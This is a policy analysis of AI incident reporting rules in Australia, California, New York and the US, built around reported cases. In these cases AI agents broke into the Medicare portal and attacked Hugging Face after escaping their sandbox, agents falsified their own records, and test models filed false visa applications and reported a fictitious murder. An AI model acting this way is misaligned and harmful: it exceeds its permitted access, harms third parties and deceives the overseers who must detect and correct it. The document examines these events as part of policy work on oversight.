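On 23 November, the minister responsible for Services Australia, which runs Medicare, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. They are the best public record of the incident, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to set out a timeline. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into the Medicare portal at about 4–5am on 19 June, Australian eastern time (still 18 June in the United States).

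OpenAI later explained that the model could run commands on the server through the portal's public interface without logging in. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

Reports differ on when the government learned of this. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays the Guardian's date of mid-September, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives 10 September. The tabled documents show that OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September. Agency staff first saw it the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, which may explain the mid-September date.

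| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI or the agency |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A proper contact point, and rules on whom to alert next |

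The documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. If someone at the company noticed it earlier, OpenAI took less than 54 days to detect it and then more than 29 days to report it.

### Why nobody noticed for two months

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It was looking for training incidents because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, it might have found the breach much later or not at all. The review was unfinished when OpenAI first wrote to Australia. By 10 October it had notified the authorities of a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), and it was reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

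Services Australia does not appear to have noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed it might not have come to light without the company's email. Kwon also called the breaches "not super sophisticated", which makes it harder to excuse the agency for missing this one. In 2024, the national auditor found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). But the audit mainly criticised how the agency would keep services running and recover after a major breach, so it doesn't explain why the agency missed a small one.

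Anthropic's head of safeguards told parliament that the company had also searched, reviewing "hundreds of millions of transcripts", and had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

### Why OpenAI waited another month

Kwon answered questions about the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where he called the company's response "not good enough". OpenAI had waited partly because it wanted to learn more of the facts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had thought of the breach as a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

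That helps explain why they wrote to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. People who use such an inbox usually want the agency to check a flaw and fix it, and OpenAI's email similarly described a "security vulnerability". But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had already exploited the flaw. The agency's security team concentrated on whether the vulnerability was real, the sensible first step for a tip-off. Australia's AI Safety Institute was better placed to ask why an agent doing research had attacked a government server, but it did not hear about the incident for nine days.

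OpenAI had a much more senior contact available. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman may not have known about the breach, but his security team had recorded it about three weeks before the meeting.

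Kwon said OpenAI would now notify the affected party even before it fully understood an incident. He also supported a mandatory framework because it would set "clear expectations", and said staff had been trying to devise a standard for their voluntary actions. The lack of a standard explains the choice of inbox better than it explains the 29-day delay, because a company doesn't need a legal standard to know that a government would want to hear promptly about a break-in.

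### What Australia has decided

In April 2026, responding to an earlier Senate inquiry, the Australian Government said established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks (*Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*, 2026). It was already moving towards a reporting duty before the Medicare breach became public. On 18 September, a day before the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach, cmwlsn (2026) wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that proposed national standards could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents. The breach therefore probably strengthened the case for a policy that officials were already drafting.

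The government then commissioned a rapid review, led by the Prime Minister's department with several other bodies, including Services Australia. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot see how the agency's own part in the delay was judged in a review it helped conduct.

Ministers also announced plans for a law on frontier AI companies, which they describe as those with the most sophisticated models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed obligations. Companies would have to:

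- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. Some of it was a stated intention to legislate, and some was only a promise to consider options.

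| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Six obligations on developers | Ministers say they will legislate, with a bill planned for 2027. They have published no draft, start date or threshold for which models count. |
| Timed incident reports | Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider" them. Ministers have promised mandatory "rapid" notification but have set no deadline. |
| Protection for those who report | Recommendation 4 asks the government to explore options, covering near misses as well as incidents. |
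| New criminal offences | Recommendation 8 asks departments to consider options. |
| AI safety regulator | Ministers "will propose" one, with power to enforce significant penalties. |
| Stocktake of government systems that agents could exploit | The Home Affairs department has ordered it, to be finished by March 2027. |

Head Topics goes further than these commitments by listing the creation of a criminal offence among the recommendations, when the government has agreed only to consider one. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) correctly notes that the published review creates no new duty. Still, ministers have promised to legislate for mandatory reporting, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament they would welcome it.

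A parliamentary committee on AI published its final report in late November, with 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the report calls for clear reporting deadlines, independent evaluation and auditing, but it doesn't change the law.

### The proposal applied to the June breach

If Australia had already required companies to report within five days of discovering an incident, as the EU's code does for a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August. The government would have learned of the breach 24 days sooner, but still 59 days after it happened. Even a rule requiring notice on the day of discovery would have left a delay of 54 days, the time between the breach and its discovery.

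Those days mattered because the portal was exposed until the agency fixed it in September, and anyone else who found the flaw before then could have used it too. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the usual time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, a reporting deadline of a few days offers limited protection against other attackers, and early detection matters much more.

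Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored training runs in real time, with an alarm if a model used the internet in a way it was not meant to. He said this had let the company alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. If the 48 hours ran from the hack itself, that is much faster than 83 days. Monitoring doesn't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI had also changed its notification policy and was about to face a public hearing. But the company could not have given notice that quickly if it had taken two months to detect the hack.

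The proposed obligation to maintain security controls during development could make such monitoring compulsory, and it is the part of the plan most relevant to the longer delay. It would need to specifically require companies to check what their agents do to outside systems, because a company could protect its own network very well and still fail to notice an agent breaking into someone else's.

Independent evaluation would have helped only if it covered internal models, because the agent involved in June was not public. The parliamentary committee would go further and place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI could have told Australia about the breach in mid-August, without waiting for the company to decide whom to notify. In June, however, the evaluator would have known no more than OpenAI's staff did, unless the evaluator had asked whether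 anyone was checking the logs.

The law's definition of an incident will determine whether the June breach would have been reportable. Recommendation 3 refers to "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", which would cover it. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "minor" for personal privacy and did not directly answer when asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws. If parliament limits the duty to serious harm, the new law might not cover the breach that prompted it.

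The definition of discovery matters almost as much. OpenAI waited because it wanted more facts, and another company could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. Counting the deadline from when a company reasonably suspects an incident would prevent this, but the government would receive more reports that were incomplete or turned out to be wrong.

### Penalties and protection for those who report

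The possible offences would give companies a reason to look harder for incidents. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and its developer did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Another is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the new rules. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are almost too rich to fine. For now, OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they have not determined whether one took place.

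Criminal liability could also make a company's lawyers more cautious about what it reports. To counter this, the committee recommends extending Australia's "limited use" protections, so that regulators could not penalise a company on the basis of information it had been required to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. They could still penalise it using evidence from their own investigations. This would protect companies more firmly than the EU code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it works only if the regulator can investigate without the company's account. In June's case, nearly all the evidence about why the agent broke in was on OpenAI's servers.

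### Who would read the reports

The proposed regulator would enforce the rules, and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not said how many technical staff the regulator would have. It was still setting up the institute in April, and little information about the institute's size is public. The institute's first publication, a study of the risks when AI agents from different organisations interact, came out in August. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) reports that the industry department commissioned the study from an outside body, the Gradient Institute. Buying in expertise is reasonable for a new organisation, but a commissioned study takes months, and an incident report needs an expert who can assess it the same day.

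The committee recommended more funding for the institute. In its magazine Information Age, the Australian Computer Society asked where the skilled people needed for the plan would come from (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Services Australia had staff who could deal with the security flaw. Its operations centre works around the clock, and staff began checking OpenAI's claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed it by the next day. The confirmation came five days after the email, mostly because the message waited in an inbox and then a weekend passed. Albanese said the national standards, due by the end of 2026, would set a proper way to notify the government, which should fix that problem cheaply. Working out why an agent attacked the portal, and whether the developer's fix would prevent another attack, requires specialists who can interpret training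 records and agent transcripts. The institute would have to provide them from its own staff or borrow them from its counterparts abroad.

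## California, New York and the US federal government

California's reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. New York has adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. The federal government dropped its own reporting requirement in January 2025 and has since told companies that they must report incidents, without saying which law requires it.

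### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, which train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the duties as they stood just before the bill passed.

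| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), in confidence |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | The public |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | The public |
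| Send summaries of risk assessments about internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence |

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
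4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

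Under SB 53's first category of incident, a thief could copy a frontier model's weights and the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. The EU's code requires developers to report the same theft within five days. An earlier version of SB 53 was broader, but legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, one of several changes they made to meet opponents' objections.

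A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The text of the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists what Cal OES's reporting form must include:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
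- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

A company could fit all of this into a paragraph. The EU's template also covers the model involved, the chain of events, the cause and the company's response. A California developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

### Whether the law covered the Hugging Face breach

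The first three kinds of incident all require harm that nobody has reported in this case. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, therefore test the breach against the fourth kind, which applies only if all its conditions are met. They wrote in July, when much less was known about what the agents had done.

At that point it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had got around restrictions to obtain the answers to a test, but Arnold and Llerena note that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve it. The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when METR reported that agents had falsified some of their own records. But the falsifications it found were small and obvious, so OpenAI could still have argued that the agents had not used deception to get past its monitoring.

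The agents were taking a hacking test at the time. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether models could break into programs through known kinds of flaw and, as Arnold and Llerena argue, not to elicit an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

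The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far from the mass injuries or billion-dollar losses in the definition, since it injured nobody and cost relatively little. But the fourth kind of incident requires evidence of greater risk rather than actual harm, and the breach involved an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, two of the three routes to catastrophe that the law names. The law doesn't specify how large an increase must be to count as material, or what to compare it with, so a developer could reasonably have argued for or against reporting the breach.

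That is a bad result for a duty that OpenAI could have met with one paragraph. Arnold and Llerena also point out that nobody can establish whether a model was deceptive, or how much risk its behaviour revealed, without investigating, yet governments want incident reports partly so that they know what to investigate. They would keep the demanding conditions for more onerous disclosures and require a short notice in a much wider range of cases.

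The definition also doesn't cover deception of anyone other than the developer. In October it emerged that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing. A model that files a false application is deceiving the government, but the fourth kind doesn't apply unless the model also deceives its developer.

### No known filing

At a legislative hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, replied that it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to a transcript of the hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).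 He did not identify any filing. He had already told the committee that the state knew about the summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosure, not from a reporting obligation.

No incident report under SB 53 is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests and Snow did not give a direct answer. At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

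It is also hard to tell how carefully the state considered the breach. Snow did not say which threshold OpenAI had failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan's list of the law's requirements mentioned computing power, money, 50 deaths or injuries, and a billion dollars of damage, but not deception, and Snow did not add it. The briefing that legislators received, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits deception, describing reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Cal OES may have analysed the deception provision privately, but its public statements don't show that it did.

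If OpenAI had owed a report, the deadline would have been about 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents as the likely attackers. Snow testified six days later, and METR's evidence on falsified records appeared on 26 August, so Cal OES could have reconsidered its view. Instead, a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to have a threshold, but it does not explain why an attack by hundreds of agents that had escaped from their developer should fall below it.

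Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that OpenAI's forthcoming account would probably be more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53. She was almost certainly right, given the four items an SB 53 report contains, but this meant the state depended heavily on what companies chose to publish. An OpenAI representative told the same hearing that the company was being very transparent about Hugging Face. At the time, nobody outside the company had yet connected its agents with DseWiki, although visitors from OpenAI's addresses had viewed that site in June.

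Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, which would also have required annual audits by outside firms. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but after the breach its leaders called for the state to strengthen SB 53. Newsom's office responded to criticism by saying SB 53 was designed to be updated. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. Changing the trigger for incident reports would therefore probably take another bill.

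### The Office of Emergency Services

Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters. Its proposed budget for 2026–27 provides $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to California Senate Budget Subcommittee No. 5, and its divisions include seismic safety, recovery and public safety communications. About $2.2 billion of the money comes from a federal trust fund. These figures are very weak evidence of its capacity to read AI reports, and the state has not published how many specialists work on SB 53.

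Incident reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES's homeland security division. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, developers and members of the public can report incidents through a secure portal, which also accepts the confidential summaries of internal risk. The center is a reasonable place to report a break-in, because its staff already share information about threats with companies, local governments and federal agencies. They can warn other likely targets and help the victim fix the vulnerability. They would have more trouble explaining why hundreds of AI agents cooperated in an attack, because that requires knowledge of how the developer trained them.

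Snow told the committee that in the summer's incidents "there was no attacker", unlike the cyber threats his office usually briefed legislators about. He also said the center was still drawing up standard procedures for an AI incident, including which agencies should take part. The state was therefore still deciding what to do with a report more than seven months after the law took effect. After the incidents, the center briefed developers on their obligations and scheduled further meetings.

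The statute requires Cal OES to "review" reports from developers and allows it to review those from the public. It doesn't define "review", and the reporting section gives the office no power to demand logs, interview engineers or test a model. An official who finds a report unconvincing can ask the company for more. The Attorney General can go further, and the current one, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The state's Department of Justice, which he leads, has also requested money for its new duties. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* puts the request at $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding, with consultants costing about $250,000 a year. The money would pay for enforcement by the department but not for staff at Cal OES to read the reports.

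Cal OES could draw on outside expertise. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal laboratory in California, told the August hearing that it runs test beds to measure how much an AI system helps an attacker, particularly against energy systems. The law allows Cal OES to share incident reports with the federal government and state agencies, provided it strongly considers the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Sharing would still help only if the four-item report contained something for a specialist to examine.

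The confidential summaries of internal risk could be more informative, because all the summer's major incidents involved models that companies were training or testing. A large frontier developer must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Legislators originally planned to make developers publish these assessments. Officials could compare successive summaries to see whether a company was giving its models wider permissions or finding more attempts to evade oversight.

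But the duty applies to a summary of "any" assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule encourages companies to do weaker assessments or none at all. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage risk from internal use, and to follow those frameworks, though the strength of this protection depends on what each company has written.

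The law also limits who can see the summaries. It lets Cal OES or the Attorney General pass incident reports and reports from employees to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but it does not list internal-risk summaries among the documents they may share. Cal OES must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. These precautions protect sensitive information about unreleased models, but they may leave a small group of staff to interpret the most technical documents the office receives without much outside help.

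Legislators will get their first overview from an annual report, required from 1 January 2027, which must contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The incident reports themselves are closed to public records requests, and officials may redact companies' trade secrets even from reports they share with lawmakers (CalMatters, 2025). With so few developers covered, anonymity may be hard to preserve. If one company had filed one report, almost any detail would identify it. If none had filed, the overview would at least answer Bauer-Kahan's question, but it would not show whether developers had found nothing or had decided that what they found did not count as an incident.

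### What outsiders can check

SB 53 requires large developers to tell the public more than they must tell Cal OES in an incident report. A large developer's framework must describe, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, which it can do in a system card. The developer must by law follow its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has done so.

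In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said the company had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework called for at that risk level. OpenAI denied the allegation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards to apply only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods.

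Anyone could spot the apparent mismatch by comparing two public documents, without a portal or technical staff. Settling the dispute is harder, because someone first has to decide what the framework meant, and a company that wrote an ambiguous rule has an interest in reading it narrowly. Under OpenAI's reading, someone also has to judge how long the model could work on its own, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company. The law excuses a misleading statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which gives a company with an ambiguous framework another defence.

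The maximum penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. It is negligible for OpenAI or Anthropic, so the law's effect on them will depend more on publicity and on their wish to stay on good terms with the state.

Employees can also expose a false statement. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a reasonable belief that their employer has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The final bill removed contractors from the whistleblower protection. This is a significant gap if developers use contractors to run evaluations or review logs, because they may be the first to see an agent do something it shouldn't.

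### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definition as SB 53, so the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts there, but its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours. If the duty to report had begun when OpenAI identified its agents on about 20 July, a report would have been due by 23 July, twelve days earlier than in California.

A shorter deadline is useful if other companies are still exposed to the same danger, but it does not make companies report incidents that fall outside the definition. New York's three-day deadline also gives a company less time to decide whether a model's behaviour was deceptive or showed increased risk. New York may therefore get less complete reports than California, and its staff will need to follow up on them.

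New York has given more thought to who those staff are. It is creating a dedicated office, known as DIGIT, to oversee the law, and an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, a state university. An office that works mainly on AI can learn from one report how to read the next, which may be harder for a disaster agency that also handles wildfires and floods. The university could supply people able to rerun a test or examine a transcript. The arrangement's success will depend on how many specialists the state can hire and whether developers give the centre the model versions and records it needs. A laboratory that can test only the public version of a model could not have investigated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

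Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition, according to Arnold and Llerena, but it adds independent audits. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. An auditor can work inside a company, see records that never reach the state, and check whether the company follows its own safety policy. The state then needs people who can read an audit, which is easier than reading thousands of agent transcripts. Audits only partly replace technical staff, because someone still has to decide whether the auditor examined the right things. METR's investigation of Hugging Face was expert and independent, but OpenAI limited the dates it covered and excluded the company's safeguards. An official who knew nothing about AI might have mistaken it for a complete review. A statute can prevent this by specifying what the audit must cover, but only if its drafters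 know what to include. Annual audits would also come too late to guide the response to an incident.

### The federal duty that lapsed

The federal government once imposed a broader reporting duty than any of these states. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about the models' training, the protection of their weights, and their results in safety tests.

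In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made this reporting a regular duty, with reports due every quarter. Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024) reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted information on development, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or enabling non-experts to develop weapons. Companies with very large computing clusters would also have had to report.

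This duty applied whether or not there had been an incident or a release, so it needed no definition of an incident and could have covered internal research models. An official reading successive reports might have learned, before an attack occurred, that a developer's models were rapidly getting better at hacking. But the rule would not have made developers promptly report a break-in that happened between quarterly reports, and the bureau would have regularly received test results that only specialists could interpret.

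President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. No federal rule of this kind was in place when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face 18 months later.

### The Moran bill

Shortly before that attack, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, proposed a new federal duty in his AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477). The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page. By July it had no amendments and had gone no further.

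A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce after it knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists behaviour and capabilities as well as harms:

- a model attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist being shut down or gain unauthorised access
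- theft of a model's weights, a credible attempt to steal them, or a model trying to copy them out without permission
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- an unprompted ability to speed up AI research substantially, where the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety
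- certain near misses
- anything else the Secretary adds by regulation

The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify, since the agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. The bill exempts behaviour that arises solely in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. This exemption is narrower than California's. OpenAI could have tried to use it for the research model, but not for the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

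The unusual near-miss provision applies when serious harm was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as luck or another company's intervention. It doesn't apply if the developer's own controls stopped the harm. This spares companies from reporting every time their safeguards worked, but officials would lose a useful record of how close those safeguards came to failing. The requirement to report attempts to gain unauthorised access partly fills this gap. For example, a developer whose model obtained an electricity company's login would have to report it even if nothing failed.

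The report would be more useful than California's. It would have to describe any known safeguard failure or other cause and give the exact or approximate date the developer discovered the problem, which the EU's list omits. The company would have to supplement its report as it learned more. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, conduct investigations and order a company to produce records it had left out. Civil penalties could reach $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a report 30 days late could in principle cost a company $60 million.

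In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. Agencies could still act to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, enforce the reporting duty itself, and pursue the company for the underlying event using evidence they had obtained independently. These protections resemble the "limited use" protection that an Australian committee has recommended, although the ban on using the information to regulate goes further. They might make companies more candid, but they could also lead to litigation over whether a new safety requirement was a response to a danger or an unlawful use of a report.

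The bill would require the Secretary to notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report that showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any supplemental report. This would make it harder for the department to ignore an urgent report, but those ten people would rely on the department to explain it. The bill does not create or fund an office to read the reports. The Secretary would also have 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover, a technical decision that would require staff before the first report arrived.

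A rival House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create broader federal oversight. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report, and three of the four reporting triggers would apply even without harm. The bill would set up a public register of large frontier developers and have Congress's audit office report each year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies they audited.

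If Congress passed either bill, California might receive fewer reports. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal reporting law that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. Developers could then comply with the federal law instead, even if it didn't require them to send reports to California. That would spare them duplicate paperwork, but Cal OES would depend on the federal government to pass reports on.

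### The White House statement of October 2026

On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House committing them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document. On 4 October, President Trump announced an interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force, which had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

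The new group soon had an incident to deal with. Anthropic had found in late September that Claude models had submitted false visa applications during testing and, in a separate case, reported a fictitious murder to Philadelphia police. The State Department received one application in May and 19 in August, and processed none of them. The models did not compromise its systems.

The group responded in a statement to Axios that notifying the authorities and repairing the harm were a national security duty and not optional. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, adds that the group expected immediate notice and cooperation with law enforcement, and would not tolerate delay. Neither that report nor UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the Axios story through Anadolu Agency, mentions a penalty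 for noncompliance. UA.News notes that the group did not explain how the government would check compliance.

The statement is worded like a legal requirement but cites no law that imposes one. Later remarks by the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, suggest that no such law existed yet. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October he said the group was still considering mandatory reporting requirements. He called a timely and comprehensive reporting process a central priority. The group's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

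A demand from the White House can still affect companies that want government contracts or good relations with the president. But a company deciding whether to disclose an embarrassing event would not know what counts as an incident, how long "immediately" is, or what protection it would have. The four American rules would have treated the Hugging Face breach very differently, assuming OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July.

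| Rule | Status | Report due | Whether it would cover the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 4 August | Arguable; Cal OES says it does not |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 23 July | Arguable, under the same definition |
| Moran bill | Referred to committee | 27 July | Almost certainly |
| White House statement | No legal basis given | "Immediately" | Yes, but with no stated penalty |

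None of these deadlines would have helped with the visa applications in May, because Anthropic didn't find them until about four months later. As with the Medicare breach in Australia, a deadline that runs from discovery depends on the company looking for incidents in its own logs.

### Who in Washington could check a report

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal government's specialist body for testing AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Developers let it test their models under voluntary agreements, so it can examine what a model can do but cannot compel a company to hand over incident records.

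CAISI would be the obvious place to analyse reports under the Moran bill, because they would go to the department that houses it and its testers would already know some of the models. But the bill does not mention the center or give it more staff, so its testers would have to put aside pre-release testing to spend weeks on an incident. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 could add to that testing work, because it created a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before their release.

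The White House group is at least considering how to check what companies say. Its vice-chair, Scott Kupor, said on 12 October that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to companies' boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and enforce the rules. The government would still need its own technical staff to verify the auditors' work, though fewer than if it did every audit itself.

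Arnold and Llerena also suggest obtaining information from abroad. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. The Commission has an incident report from OpenAI on DseWiki and has demanded documents from the leading developers. For now, the US government might therefore learn more about some incidents at American companies by asking the Commission than by waiting to receive reports itself.

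## The UK AI Security Institute: testing without a duty to report

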